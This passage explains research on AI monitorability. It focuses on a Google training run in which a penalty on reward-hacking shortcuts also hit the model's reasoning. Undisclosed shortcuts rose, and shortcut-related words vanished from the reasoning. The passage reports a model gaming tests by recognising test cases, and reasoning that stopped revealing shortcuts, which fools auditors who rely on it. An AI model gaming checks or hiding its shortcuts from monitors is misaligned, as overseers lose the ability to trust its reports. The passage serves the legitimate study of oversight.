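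Monitoring may be getting harder in general. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many properties that help overseers catch misbehaving models are weakening.

Training can unintentionally contribute to this. A model may find shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. Developers try to penalize such shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which such a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A model can avoid that penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them in its reasoning.

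Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives details of the run, which was small and did not produce a model that Google released. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning of the run to 36.4% at the end. Words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggested a shortcut became 26% more common.

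In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything, since training could have made those words less likely without creating an intention to deceive. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google avoids penalizing what models write in their reasoning.

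A rough calculation shows how this could mislead an auditor. If the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run, there would be 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100, but only about 80 of the later 126. An auditor who counted the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would conclude that shortcuts had fallen by about 10%, when they had actually risen by 26%.
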